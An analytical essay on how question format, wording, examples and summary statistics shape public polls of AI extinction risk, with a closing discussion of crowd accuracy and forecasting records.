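The institute then went back to the public sample with a different response format. It first showed people about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then gave the chance of each disaster by filling in the X in "1-in-X".

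The median estimate for extinction from any cause by 2100 fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The median for AI-caused extinction fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. By the new figures, AI is 100 times less likely to wipe out humanity this century than lightning is to kill a given person.

Karger says in the 80,000 Hours interview that these were the same people who had given the 2% and 5% answers, but some of the 912 may not have taken part again. If the more alarmed respondents dropped out, the medians would have fallen somewhat even without a change of format. Dropouts could hardly explain a fall this large, though, unless very few people returned or many of the original answers were already tiny.

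The table below lists the public estimates. Only three rows give a figure for AI-caused extinction alone, and two of those come from the same sample.

| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP Wave 9, 2026 | Members of the public | AI-caused event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | 35% |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | 89 people at a book event | Extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development | 70% |
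| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | US adults | AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 15% |
| Tournament's public survey, percentages | 912 college graduates | Extinction by 2100 from any cause | 5% |
| Same | Same | AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 2% |
| Tournament's follow-up, "1 in X" with examples | People from the same sample | Extinction by 2100 from any cause | 1 in 15 million |
| Same | Same | AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 1 in 30 million |
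| *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* | 395 people in the US | Extinction from any cause within 50, 100 and 500 years | 1%, 5% and 20% |

### Why the answers fell

One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to give an estimate close to a number one has just seen. People who have just read the chances of being killed by lightning or of a newborn becoming president may stay close to those figures. The institute partly tested this by showing people a different list without the rarest examples. According to Karger, several respondents then chose the lowest probability on the new list.

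But the original list also included a coin toss, and anchoring alone doesn't explain why people moved towards the rare events and not towards the coin. Perhaps they chose the lowest number on the list to say that the risk was very low. The most common answer in the Rethink Priorities survey, around 1%, could mean the same thing, because 1% is the lowest whole percentage above zero. In that case, someone could answer 1% in one survey and 1 in 30 million in another without having changed their mind.

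Percentages may also discourage tiny answers. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million has to write 0.0001%, and many people would round this to zero or 1%. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that frequencies may work better for probabilities below 1%, which need decimals as percentages. Still, the median answer in the tournament's public survey for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. Since respondents could give such small percentages, the format probably can't explain the whole fall for 2100.

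*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* points out that readers who compare 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 sometimes take the second as the bigger risk because 700 is the bigger number. A respondent who made this mistake and wanted to express great alarm would write a very large X, and the survey would record them as almost certain that humanity will survive. Examples such as the coin toss should make the mistake less common, but nobody knows how many respondents made it.

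Karger's explanation is that many people have a poor grasp of small probabilities and often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He mentions an interview in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. As he recalls it, Khan said she had to be an optimist and then gave a figure of about 15%. This is also the median in the Rethink Priorities survey, so some respondents who gave similar figures may also have considered themselves optimists.

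On this view, examples improve people's answers by giving them information they lack. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, first guessed that fewer than one in a million people in the United States die from a bee or wasp sting. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. He put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. The example helped her because lightning and stings are similar risks that both kill some people every year. Neither lightning deaths nor presidential careers resemble human extinction in this way, so it isn't clear that such examples would improve an estimate of it.

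### How an experiment could separate the explanations

The follow-up changed the response format and added examples at the same time, so it can't show which change made the difference. A better experiment would randomly divide people into six groups, with three answering in percentages and three as "1 in X". Within each format, one group would see no examples, one only fairly common events and one mostly rare events. The examples would match the group's answer format, so people answering in percentages would see 0.0003% for lightning instead of 1 in 300,000.

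| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Anchoring on the examples | Rare examples lower the answers in both formats, and common examples raise them |
| Percentages discourage tiny answers | "1 in X" gives lower answers even without examples |
| Poor grasp of small probabilities | Examples make estimates of known risks more accurate in both formats |

Asking only about extinction would not show whether respondents anchor on the examples or have a poor grasp of small probabilities. Examples change the answers in either case, and nobody knows the correct answer. Polls should therefore also ask respondents to estimate risks with known frequencies, including a fairly common one such as the lifetime risk of dying in a car accident, about 1 in 100. If respondents merely anchor on the examples, examples of rare events should make their estimates of this risk too low. If the examples help them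 understand the scale, their estimates should improve for both common and rare risks. Both explanations could be right.

The institute has begun studying better ways to elicit low-probability forecasts, which *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists among five topics for further research. Karger describes a large experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking produced more accurate forecasts of improbable events than others. He was cautious about this result because it came from only a few hundred people. Even if the result holds up, it will apply most directly to events that happen often enough to count. Using the best method for estimating lightning deaths to estimate the chance of human extinction requires assuming that it also works best for extinction, which no experiment can check.

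The way a question is presented may affect specialists too. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Karger, the institute had not yet tried the "1 in X" format with examples on experts or superforecasters. They are probably less sensitive to it than the public, since superforecasters have practice with probabilities and many of the experts had thought about these risks before. But the tournament gave participants background material on AI that listed seven earlier forecasts, four of them exactly 5%. A specialist without a firm view could easily have anchored on that number.

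### When 50% means "I don't know"

High answers can be misleading too. In 1999 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that some people who answer 50% mean "fifty-fifty" as an everyday way of saying they have no idea what will happen. Such an answer is a non-attitude, given by someone who held no view before being asked. If a pollster records it as a probability, a person who knows nothing about AI risk appears to think that humanity has only an even chance of surviving.

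A small number of these answers can raise the mean a lot. Suppose that one in five people in the Rethink Priorities survey wrote 50% because they didn't know. They would account for 10 of the mean's 26 percentage points, and without them the mean would be 20%. Removing them would lower the median too, because all of these answers lie above it.

A pollster can't delete every answer of 50%, since some people believe that extinction is about as likely as not. The pollster could instead offer a "don't know" option for people without a view, or ask those who answer 50% what they meant. Either would be more reliable than guessing from a spike in the results.

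The "1 in X" format may discourage people from answering 50% to mean "I don't know". "Fifty-fifty" is a familiar phrase that translates directly into 50%, but someone with no idea is less likely to think of "1 in 2" when filling in X. If many of the original 50% answers meant "I don't know", losing them could explain part of the fall in the tournament's follow-up. They can't be the main reason, because the original medians were only 2% and 5%.

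### Mean, median or most common answer

Even with perfectly honest and well-informed respondents, a pollster has to decide how to turn many answers into one public estimate. Suppose ten people give these made-up answers, in percent:

1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 50, 90

The mode, or most common answer, is 1%. The median is 7.5%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers (5% and 10%). The mean is 22.9%. A newspaper could truthfully report that the most common estimate is 1%, or that people put the risk at almost 23% on average. If both answers of 50% meant "I don't know" and the pollster left them out, the mode would still be 1%, but the median would fall to 3% and the mean to about 16%.

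The mean is the right summary for someone who wants to combine the respondents' probabilities into one, treating every respondent as equally likely to be right. But it gives a lot of influence to people who answer 90% as a protest or a joke, and to those who say 50% because they have no better idea. In the example, the one answer of 90% contributes 9 of the mean's 22.9 percentage points.

The median limits the influence of such answers, since changing the 90% to 60% would leave it at 7.5%. It therefore also doesn't reflect how alarmed the most worried people are, even if they have good grounds for alarm. The mode depends mainly on which round numbers people like. If the four people who said 1% had instead said 0.5%, 0.8%, 1% and 1.2%, the mode would jump to 50%, although their views would barely have changed.

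The choice between median and mean matters even more for the "1 in X" answers. A median of 1 in 30 million means only that at least half of the answers were that low or lower. If one respondent in twenty wrote 1 in 10, the mean would be at least 0.5%, which is 150,000 times the median. So the change of format may have lowered the mean much less than the median, and a decision-maker who averages the answers could still get a substantial probability of extinction.

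## How answers change with the wording and with information

In the tournament's follow-up, the public's estimates of extinction risk fell sharply when people gave them as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. This is a reason to distrust the estimates, because both formats express the chance of the same event. A thoughtful respondent should, however, answer differently if a pollster asks about the next ten years instead of the whole future, because that is a different event.

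Two polls that word a question differently usually also differ in their samples and dates, which makes the effect of wording hard to isolate. In a randomised wording experiment, the pollster gives each version of the question to a random part of one sample, so only the wording or chance can explain a difference between the groups.

### Testing the wording of one question

YouGov tested the effect of background information in its second poll of April 2023. It asked a random third of the 1,000 respondents whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, without giving any background, and 57% said they would. Another third first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 61% supported it. The remaining third also read that critics thought the leaders' letter overstated the risks and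 threatened valuable research, and 60% supported the pause.

With about 333 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 7.5 points. All of these gaps could therefore be due to chance, but a real effect of a few points could also go undetected in groups this small.

YouGov's first poll, on 3 April, used the same wording as the version that mentioned only the leaders' fears, and 69% supported a pause. The two results for this wording were 8 points apart, a bigger gap than any between the three wordings. In the second poll, the question also came after those about extinction, and the open letter was fresher news on 3 April. A gap of this size between two separate polls is therefore poor evidence that wording matters.

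Rethink Priorities found lower support for a pause. In its poll of 2,444 people on 14 April 2023, 51% of American adults supported a pause and 25% opposed it (Elsey and Moss, 2023, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*). The question mentioned only "some" technology leaders and included the view of others who disagreed. Elsey and Moss thought this more neutral wording might explain the lower support, but the poll also offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose, and that alone could account for the difference.

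How a pollster describes AI might have a larger effect. In a Monmouth University poll from early 2023, 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while 41% expected more harm. A few months later, a Rethink Priorities poll found 48% expecting more good and 31% more harm. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Elsey and Moss suspect made hostile machines easier to imagine. The two polls also offered different answer options, so the description may explain only part of the gap.

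Replacing the term "AI" with "robots" seems to matter less. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reports that 83% of Americans agreed in 2018 that the technology "requires careful management", with no significant difference between questions about AI, robots or both. However, that statement is hard to disagree with, which left little room for a difference to appear.

### Adding a time limit

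When YouGov asked Americans how likely AI was to end humanity, without giving a time limit, 44% said it was at least somewhat likely. Three days after that poll closed, Rethink Priorities asked about fixed periods, and 9% said AI-caused extinction was at least moderately likely within 10 years, while 22% said so for 50 years.

The answer scales also differed. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely" as a step below "moderately likely". A person who thinks the chance is about 10% might choose "somewhat likely" in YouGov's poll and "slightly likely" in Rethink Priorities' poll. Some of the gap between 44% and 22% may therefore come from the scales rather than from a change over time.

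The 10-year and 50-year figures are easier to compare because they come from the same sample and the same scale. The increase from 9% to 22% is also what one would expect from people who think consistently. Suppose someone believes that AI has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity in any given decade. The chance over 50 years is then

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

If this person calls any probability above 20% "moderately likely", they will use that phrase for the risk over the next 50 years but not for the risk over the next 10.

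A question's time limit can also change the gap between groups. In YouGov's poll, 30% of adults under 30 thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, from any cause, compared with 13% of people aged 65 and over. The gap was smaller for longer periods. The two age groups therefore differed partly in how soon they expected the end, and a question without a time limit would miss much of that difference.

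### Choosing AI from a list or naming it unprompted

In 2023, about 17% of people in Britain chose robots or AI when YouGov showed them a list and asked for up to three likely causes of human extinction. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down, without a list, the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. After weighting, an estimated 9% mentioned AI, robots or something similar.

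The list may have raised the figure for AI by more than these 8 points, because most people in the open survey named three causes, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two each. When people name more causes, the share for every cause should rise. The share for climate change was indeed higher in the open survey (58%, compared with 38% from the list), but the share for AI was lower.

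Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations. AI may not occur to people until they see it on a list, and then it seems plausible. Or they may think of it but feel silly writing it down, and seeing it on a list reassures them that it is an acceptable answer.

The organisation's American poll of April 2023 included a rough check for this kind of embarrassment. People who hide a belief may still reveal it when they guess what others think. On average, respondents guessed that 18% of the population considered AI-caused extinction at least moderately likely within ten years, and the median guess was 13%, but only 9% said so themselves. The gap could mean that some people hid their views, but respondents may also have overestimated how alarmed others were.

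The share of Americans who name AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of human extinction has risen sharply. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports five surveys by the observatory, which campaigns for awareness of extinction risks. Each time, it asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. The share who mentioned AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% after the summer of 2026.

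The latest rise was 10 points. With samples of 300, its margin of error is about 7 points, so sampling error can't easily explain it. But the respondents came from Prolific, whose users aren't a random sample of Americans. The observatory calls the method rough, reports that some participants didn't take the questions seriously, and says the 34% means little on its own. The increase is more informative than the level, as long as Prolific's users haven't changed much since 2022.

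YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an August 2025 poll of 1,128 American citizens, 16% of whom picked robots or AI from a list of extinction causes. Four months later, 24% of the observatory's respondents named AI without being shown a list. Either a list doesn't always give the higher figure, as it did in Britain, or the difference between the samples outweighed the list's effect.

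The effect of lists is clearer in comparison with questions that ask about each cause separately. In April 2023, YouGov asked respondents to rate how likely each cause was to wipe out humanity. In August 2025, it let respondents choose up to three causes from a list.

| Cause | At least somewhat likely, April 2023 | Among up to three likeliest causes, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 70% | 55% |
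| AI | 44% | 16% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

Respondents can call every cause likely when they rate causes one by one, but they have to leave most out when they can pick only a few. This reduces the share for a cause more the less plausible it is. If a quarter of Americans had really expected an alien invasion to end humanity, more than 2% would presumably have picked it two years later. The ratings therefore probably overstate belief in AI-caused extinction too, but it is unclear by how much.

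The strictest version of the question allows only one choice. In Rethink Priorities' American poll, 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. More than 4% may have taken AI seriously, since someone could consider it a grave danger but still think nuclear war more likely to cause extinction.

Limiting how many answers people can pick can also create misleading differences between groups. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI as one of their three picks. But 56% of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so Republicans had more picks left for other causes. They may not have considered AI any more dangerous than Democrats did.

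### Concern, daily worry and political priority

YouGov found in April 2023 that 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. Days later, 72% of respondents to a Rethink Priorities poll said they worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. Another 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more.

Fewer people said they worried about AI than expressed concern about extinction, even though the question about worry covered every negative effect on their own lives and on society, including lost jobs. This suggests that many people express concern when a pollster raises the subject but rarely think about it otherwise. Elsey and Moss also found that worry was less closely associated with expecting AI to cause extinction than with expecting it to do more harm than good.

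Answers differ even more on questions about political priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard study from the previous section, compares several groups' responses to the statement that the world should give AI extinction risk the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. But Jain reports that only 6% of voters included AI when The Argument asked them in 2026 for their two most important issues.

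Respondents who agree that AI risk should be a global priority can say the same about pandemics, nuclear war and everything else. When they can choose only two issues, picking AI means leaving out the cost of living or health care.

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25% said so without ranking AI among their top two issues, which leaves about 2% who did both. In all, 6% ranked AI in their top two, so about 4% did so without considering extinction likely. AI was therefore a top-two issue for about 7% of voters who thought extinction likely and about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have made hardly any difference to whether voters ranked AI as a top issue.

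Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical to people until it affects their own lives. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper on how advocates should communicate AI risk, makes a similar argument. It attributes the lack of sustained public engagement partly to people's wish to avoid thinking about death, and finds that concern rises when the subject is a nearby harm such as job loss. Voters may also expect extinction to come long after the next election, or doubt that politicians can prevent it.

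Another explanation is that many voters who say "likely" don't believe it in a way that would affect their choices. The poll can't distinguish this from the other explanations. It would help to ask voters who say "likely" how soon they expect extinction and whether they think a government could prevent it.

### Policy preferences under different wordings

Preferences about regulation appear steadier. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Across eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI, support ranged from 59% for government testing of national-security risks to 78% for mandatory safety standards rather than no regulation. In every question, supporters of oversight outnumbered opponents by more than two to one.

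Several of the questions included arguments for both sides, which makes the result more convincing. But the questions also described different policies, such as required rather than voluntary reviews, or government rather than company standards. They therefore show that many kinds of oversight are popular, not that one policy keeps its support under eight wordings.

The survey also had voters choose between pairs of three policies, and the results are consistent with one another.

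| Choice | Share for the first policy | Share for the second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Safety standards or a temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

Voters as a group put safety standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. If most of them had answered at random, the results would have been close to even. Support for a ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was safety standards, so a newspaper could truthfully report either figure. Support for a ban on new local data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, also depended on the alternative. It was 57% when the alternative was data centres without any AI rules and 38% when the alternative included safety rules.

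The institute's highest figures come from asking people whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement. For example, 84% agreed with a single statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems and that Congress should make sure this risk is addressed. A respondent who doubted the risk but wanted Congress to be careful had no good way to answer, so the 84% doesn't show how many people believe in the risk.

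The AI Policy Institute says it used split-sample experiments, in which different people see different wordings, for several topics. But its *AI Toplines* (2026), which contains the full questionnaire, marks two background questions as going to only part of the sample and none of the policy questions. If everyone answered all the versions, some people may have noticed the similarity and tried to be consistent, which would make their preferences look steadier than they are.

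### What a news item or a public talk changes

Information can also change people's answers. The Existential Risk Observatory tested this in ten surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch participants. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after reading an article or watching a video about the danger. The mean estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did. On average, 40% of participants added AI to their list of likely extinction causes or moved it higher, though this share ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video.

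All 500 participants saw an item about AI, so there was no control group. People who have just watched a video about a danger can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for. The observatory did not measure how long the change lasted, but it cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If half persisted here, the lasting increase would be about 3.4 points.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers 89 attendees gave before and after the Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. Soares and Kestin also wrote the paper.

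The attendees' median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 attendees, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

The change depended strongly on how much people said they had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

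| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were only two people, so this is weak evidence that experts found the counterarguments persuasive. The difference between newcomers and people who knew the subject well is clearer. After little more than an hour, newcomers also became more confident in their answers than the audience as a whole.

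The audience was self-selected, and only about half of the roughly 180 people there completed both surveys. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though their answers were anonymous. Nobody surveyed them again weeks later. The study therefore shows that estimates can move quickly, but it shows little about how far an average citizen's estimate would move or whether the change would last.

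*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research by Hoes and Gilardi in which people who encountered stories about existential risk from AI became more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about AI's current harms.

A deliberative poll would be a better test of what informed citizens think. Organisers recruit a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material and have them discuss it in small groups. Participants can question experts who disagree with one another, and they answer the same survey before and after. A control group that only answers the survey would show how much opinion had changed for other reasons. If estimates converged whichever expert spoke first, the resulting figure would be better evidence of an informed public view than answers given after one talk.

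### Answers made up on the spot

The large shifts among newcomers suggest that many poll answers may be non-attitudes, like an answer of 50% from someone who has no idea. The political scientist Philip Converse developed this idea in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using a survey of the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people switched sides between interviews, and their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as they predicted their 1958 answers. If people had gradually changed their minds, the 1956 answers should have predicted the 1960 answers less well. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views and the rest answered more or less at random.

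Non-attitudes can distort a poll badly when the true share is small. Suppose respondents must say whether AI-caused extinction is likely or unlikely. A share s of them hold a real view, and among these a share q think it likely. Everyone else answers as if tossing a coin. The poll will then find that the share who call extinction likely is

s × q + (1 − s) / 2

Suppose half of the respondents have a view, and 10% of them think extinction is likely. If the other half choose between "likely" and "unlikely" at random, the poll result will be 30% "likely", three times the share among people with a view.

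Asking the same people twice would reveal the problem. In this model, everyone with a real view repeats their answer, and half of the others do so by chance. The share who repeat their answer is therefore s + (1 − s) / 2, which is 75% in the example. A pollster who observed that 75% could work backwards to find that s is one half and q is 10%. Real people don't fit the model this neatly, but the calculation shows why repeated interviews are valuable. A steady national total doesn't show that people hold real views, because random answers also add up to about the same total every time.

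The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves of a survey in which a panel of American adults answered the same core questions about AI. The first wave ran in February and March 2026 with 1,330 respondents, and the second in June and July with 1,320. If enough people took part in both waves, comparing each person's answers would show how stable opinions about AI are. Measuring the stability of opinions about extinction would likewise require asking the same people the same question about it more than once.

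In a 1980 study, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. Many people may likewise be answering poll questions about AI without knowing much about it. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 40% of Americans said they understood the issues surrounding AI not very much or not at all.

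John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people hold conflicting considerations and answer a pollster's question from whichever come to mind first. Which ones come to mind depends on recent news and on the question itself. Someone might worry about AI after reading about the attack on Hugging Face, but also remember that earlier predictions of doom were wrong. Their answer would change from one week to the next, but not at random.

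Zaller's theory also fits the pattern at Harvard. He expected people who follow politics least to be easy to persuade but unlikely to hear a message, and well-informed people to hear it but have counterarguments ready. Everybody at a public talk hears the message, so the least informed should change their views most, as they did.

People can still give a reasonable opinion on a question they hadn't considered before being asked. A resident who has never wondered whether the local bridge would survive a flood can think about its age and how high the river rose last time, and give a sensible answer within a minute. Nobody could reason this way about the Public Affairs Act, because it didn't exist. People do know some relevant things about AI, such as what it can already do and whether the companies that build it seem trustworthy.

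On this view, it matters whether an answer responds to relevant reasons, not how recently the person formed it. The polls give mixed evidence. Respondents gave higher answers for 50 years than for 10, as they should, and hardly changed their views on a pause when YouGov reworded the question. But they gave very different probabilities when answering in percentages than when answering in odds, and many called an alien invasion likely when they rated it separately. Respondents may have a fairly good sense of which dangers are greater without having any particular probability in mind.

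### Rankings, direction and levels

People's ranking of the dangers is the most consistent result across question formats. In the table, the British open-recall figures are for nuclear or similar weapons and for cosmic events in general.

| Poll and question | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic | Asteroid | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, April 2023, at least somewhat concerned | 66% | 52% | 53% | 37% | 46% |
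| YouGov, Britain, 2023, list | 55% | 38% | 29% | 20% | 17% |
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024, open recall | 42% | 58% | 37% | 25% | 9% |
| YouGov, US, August 2025, list | 55% | 34% | 26% | 22% | 16% |

AI ranks below nuclear war, climate change and pandemics in all four polls, although the percentages vary widely. Its rank relative to asteroids depends on the question, since people were more concerned about AI than about asteroids but named or picked asteroids more often. All four polls predate the summer of 2026. If the share of people who name AI without prompting has risen as fast as the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys suggest, AI may have moved up since these polls were taken.

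Americans' tendency to be more concerned than excited about AI is also fairly stable. Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since, including the latest in June 2026. About 10% were more excited, and most of the rest were equally concerned and excited. The AI Policy Institute used a different scale in June 2026 and found 56% more concerned and 18% more excited.

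Results are less stable for some measures of pessimism and some groups. The Monmouth and Rethink Priorities polls of 2023 differed on whether more people expected good or harm from AI. In the institute's 2026 survey, concern about AI in general rose with age, from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those aged 65 and over. But in YouGov's 2023 poll, the youngest adults were twice as likely as the oldest to be concerned about AI ending humanity. Older people may dislike AI more but be less likely to expect it to end humanity, or the pattern may have changed in the three years between the polls.

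The level of belief in AI-caused extinction is the least stable result. Within about two weeks in April 2023, polls found that 4% of Americans considered AI the most likely cause of extinction, 9% thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, 22% thought so for 50 years, and 44% considered it at least somewhat likely at some point. These answers do not contradict one another, because the questions differ. But none of the figures is a probability of extinction, and a decision-maker could not tell from any one of them what probability the public would assign.

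## Whether lay estimates are accurate

Even if a poll yielded one clear figure for the public's probability of extinction, a decision-maker would want to know whether such figures tend to be right. The usual test is to compare the probabilities forecasters gave for many events with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A person who gave rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

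Nobody can score forecasts of extinction this way, because no one would be left to do it if extinction happened, and survival to 2100 would barely separate good forecasts from bad ones. A 2% forecast implies a 98% chance of survival and a 15% forecast implies 85%, so survival would favour the lower forecast by a factor of only 0.98/0.85, or 1.15. It would favour a forecast of 1 in 30 million over one of 2% by a factor of only about 1.02.

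Researchers have looked for ways to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, mention several that the panel might use. One is reciprocal scoring, in which people earn points by predicting what other forecasters will say. This rewards careful thought, but if the other forecasters share a mistake, those who predict it score best. The remaining evidence on lay accuracy is indirect.

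### When a crowd is more accurate than its members

Polls have far more respondents than expert surveys, and a large group can be more accurate than the people in it. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out one version of this in 1785. In his jury theorem, n voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each votes independently and has the same probability p of being right. If n is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

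Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. With 1,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 74% of the time. With 10,001 such voters it is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 49% of the time, the figures are 26% and 2%. A larger crowd magnifies whatever tendency its members have.

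The example policy uses a threshold of 1% for the probability of AI-caused extinction. Nobody knows whether the average member of the public would do slightly better or slightly worse than chance at judging whether the probability is above that threshold. People learn to judge many everyday matters by finding out when they were wrong, but nobody has had that kind of feedback about extinction.

The theorem also requires independent votes. If the 1,001 voters follow 11 news outlets, 91 voters to each, and everyone repeats their outlet's view, there are effectively only 11 votes. If each outlet is independently right 51% of the time, the majority is right only about 53% of the time. Most people have heard about extinction risk through the same few events, such as the open letters of 2023 and the attack on Hugging Face, so their answers are far from independent.

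For numerical guesses there is an identity that holds in every case:

(crowd mean − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − average of (guess − crowd mean)²

The last term is the variance of the guesses, which measures how far they spread around their mean. Suppose the true value is 2 and three people guess 1, 5 and 50. Their mean is about 18.7, with a squared error of 278. The individual squared errors are 1, 9 and 2,304, which average 771, and the variance of 494 accounts for the difference. The mean has a smaller squared error than the individuals do on average, but two of the three people guessed much closer to the true value than the mean.

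The median guess, 5, has a squared error of only 9 because the truth happens to lie near the low guesses. If the truth had been 20, the median's squared error would have been 225 and the mean's about 2. A pollster who prefers the median for extinction estimates because it reduces the influence of high answers is therefore assuming that the high answers are the wrong ones.

The identity is algebraic and holds even if the guesses aren't independent, but it doesn't guarantee that the crowd's error is small. If the truth is 2 and the guesses are 20, 21 and 22, the average individual squared error is about 361.7 and the crowd's is 361, so averaging gains almost nothing. Averaging makes a crowd accurate when its members err in different directions and their errors cancel, but it can't remove a bias that they all share.

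Even a modest tendency to err together limits what numbers can do. If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the mean of n answers is only as reliable as the mean of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a poll of 1,001 people is worth about ten independent answers, and no number of further respondents would raise this above ten. This formula covers random variation, and a bias common to everyone comes on top of it.

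The public survey run alongside the 2022 tournament suggests how large a shared bias can be. Its median estimate of the risk of AI-caused extinction differed so much between the percentage and "1 in X" answer formats that at least one of the two medians is badly wrong. Surveying more than 912 people would not have corrected this.

Crowds forecast well under better conditions than polls provide. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. Across the 12 domains, the crowds' probabilities generally matched how often the events occurred, although they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Unlike poll respondents, people on such platforms choose the questions they follow and regularly see how their forecasts turned out.

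### The public's record against experts and superforecasters

The best comparison of the three groups comes from the 2022 tournament, in which 38 of 172 questions have resolved. The resolved questions cover subjects such as bioweapons, renewable energy and AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that members of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which is like doing better than only 3% of a group. Experts and superforecasters scored almost the same as each other.

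Part of the gap may reflect effort, since tournament participants spent months on their forecasts and the public answered a paid survey. The gap is also between individuals, while a poll reports the median of a whole sample. Taking the median of the tournament participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. If taking the public's median improved accuracy as much, that median would still be about 0.8 standard deviations less accurate than a typical single participant.

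LEAP will eventually provide a better test because all three groups answer the same AI questions. But it began in June 2025, and most of its early questions concern 2027 or later. The few that events have already answered suggest that the public expected too little of AI, and usually less than the other groups did.

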